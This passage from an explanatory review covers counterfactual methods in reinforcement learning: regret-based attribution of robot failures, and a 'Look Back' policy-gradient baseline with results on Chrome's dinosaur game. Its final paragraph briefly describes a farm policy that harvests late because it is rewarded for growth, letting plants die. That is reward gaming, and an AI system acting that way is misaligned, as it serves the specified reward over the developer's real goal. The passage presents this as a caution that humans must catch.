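where $J$ is the total reward. If the regret is positive, Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of action. If it is zero, no action could have avoided the failure in that situation.

This distinction would be useful for ACTER, which can't tell an unavoidable crash from one it failed to find a way to avoid. But regret doesn't reliably separate the two cases. If the robot earns partial rewards, another action may earn a higher reward and still fail, so regret can be positive even when the failure was unavoidable. The winner's curse also inflates the estimated regret.

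For the next attempt, the robot keeps its estimates of mass and friction but assumes new disturbances. It starts with the plan that would have worked best in the failed attempt, and switches to another plan only if it does better on average and rarely does worse in the same situation. In ACTER's terms, the robot finds a valid alternative first and then considers its certainty. The chance that switching does harm depends on the causal model as well as the data. If two ways of pushing an object each work 70% of the time, switching from one to the other could turn success into failure in 0% to 30% of attempts.

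Yang and colleagues describe suitable experiments. They would copy the simulator at the start of a failed attempt, run the best alternative with the same random seed and count how often it succeeds. They would also test the retry with a new seed, and compare the estimated regret with the true regret in the simulator. But they report no results, so there is no evidence yet that the method correctly recognises unavoidable failures.

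### Learning from the same luck

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, do report experiments. Their method belongs to the policy-gradient family, which makes an action more likely if its return was better than a baseline and less likely if it was worse. The update for an action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $G$ is the return, $b$ is the baseline and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. An existing method called RLOO uses the average return of several other runs from the same state as the baseline, each with new chance events. *Look Back* replaces these with counterfactual runs that share the chance events of the original.

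Suppose the policy accelerates, crashes and gets a return of −10. If three other runs in new traffic each return 2, the difference is −12 and the policy becomes less likely to accelerate. But if the crash was unavoidable in the original traffic, three counterfactual runs also return −10, so the difference is zero and the policy isn't penalised for bad luck.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on simple problems in which an agent must choose a number that matches a signal. As the reward became noisier, the older methods quickly got worse, while the counterfactual method still learned reliably. When many agents shared one reward, simulating true counterfactuals for each agent took many extra interactions, and another method performed better with the same number of interactions. Learned counterfactual models removed the need for most of these extra interactions, and the counterfactual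 method then performed better than the other one.

The third test was Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next image. To answer what would have happened after a different action, they ran the network backwards to recover the noise behind the observed image, then ran it forwards with the new action. The obstacles in the predicted images matched the original ones about four times more closely than those from the same network used in the ordinary way. The table shows results from 15 training runs per method:

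| Runs used for the baseline | Collisions per obstacle | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| New chance events, real game | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Same chance events, real game | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| New chance events, learned model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Same chance events, learned model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The counterfactual method halved the average number of collisions, but the spread in the other rows is very large. If the figures after ± are standard deviations, the first row would fit one of the 15 policies hitting more than half of the obstacles and the other 14 hitting about 3.6%. The method may therefore help mainly by making very bad training runs rare, rather than by making a typical policy play much better. The game is also a favourable case because the obstacles appear regardless of what the player does, whereas drivers on a highway react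 to the car.

Counterfactuals can improve training even if they are wrong about individual cases. Kim and colleagues prove that training updates are correct on average if the counterfactuals are computed exactly from any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities. Either of the two sepsis models would work for training because errors about individual patients cancel out on average. But an explanation of one patient's death has to be right about that patient, and the two models disagreed about the patient who died.

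Automatic retraining also optimizes only the reward the developer specified. If the farm policy harvests late because it is rewarded for growth, better estimates of its actions' effects will help it collect those rewards more efficiently. Someone still has to notice that the plants are dying because they aren't being harvested, and change the reward.
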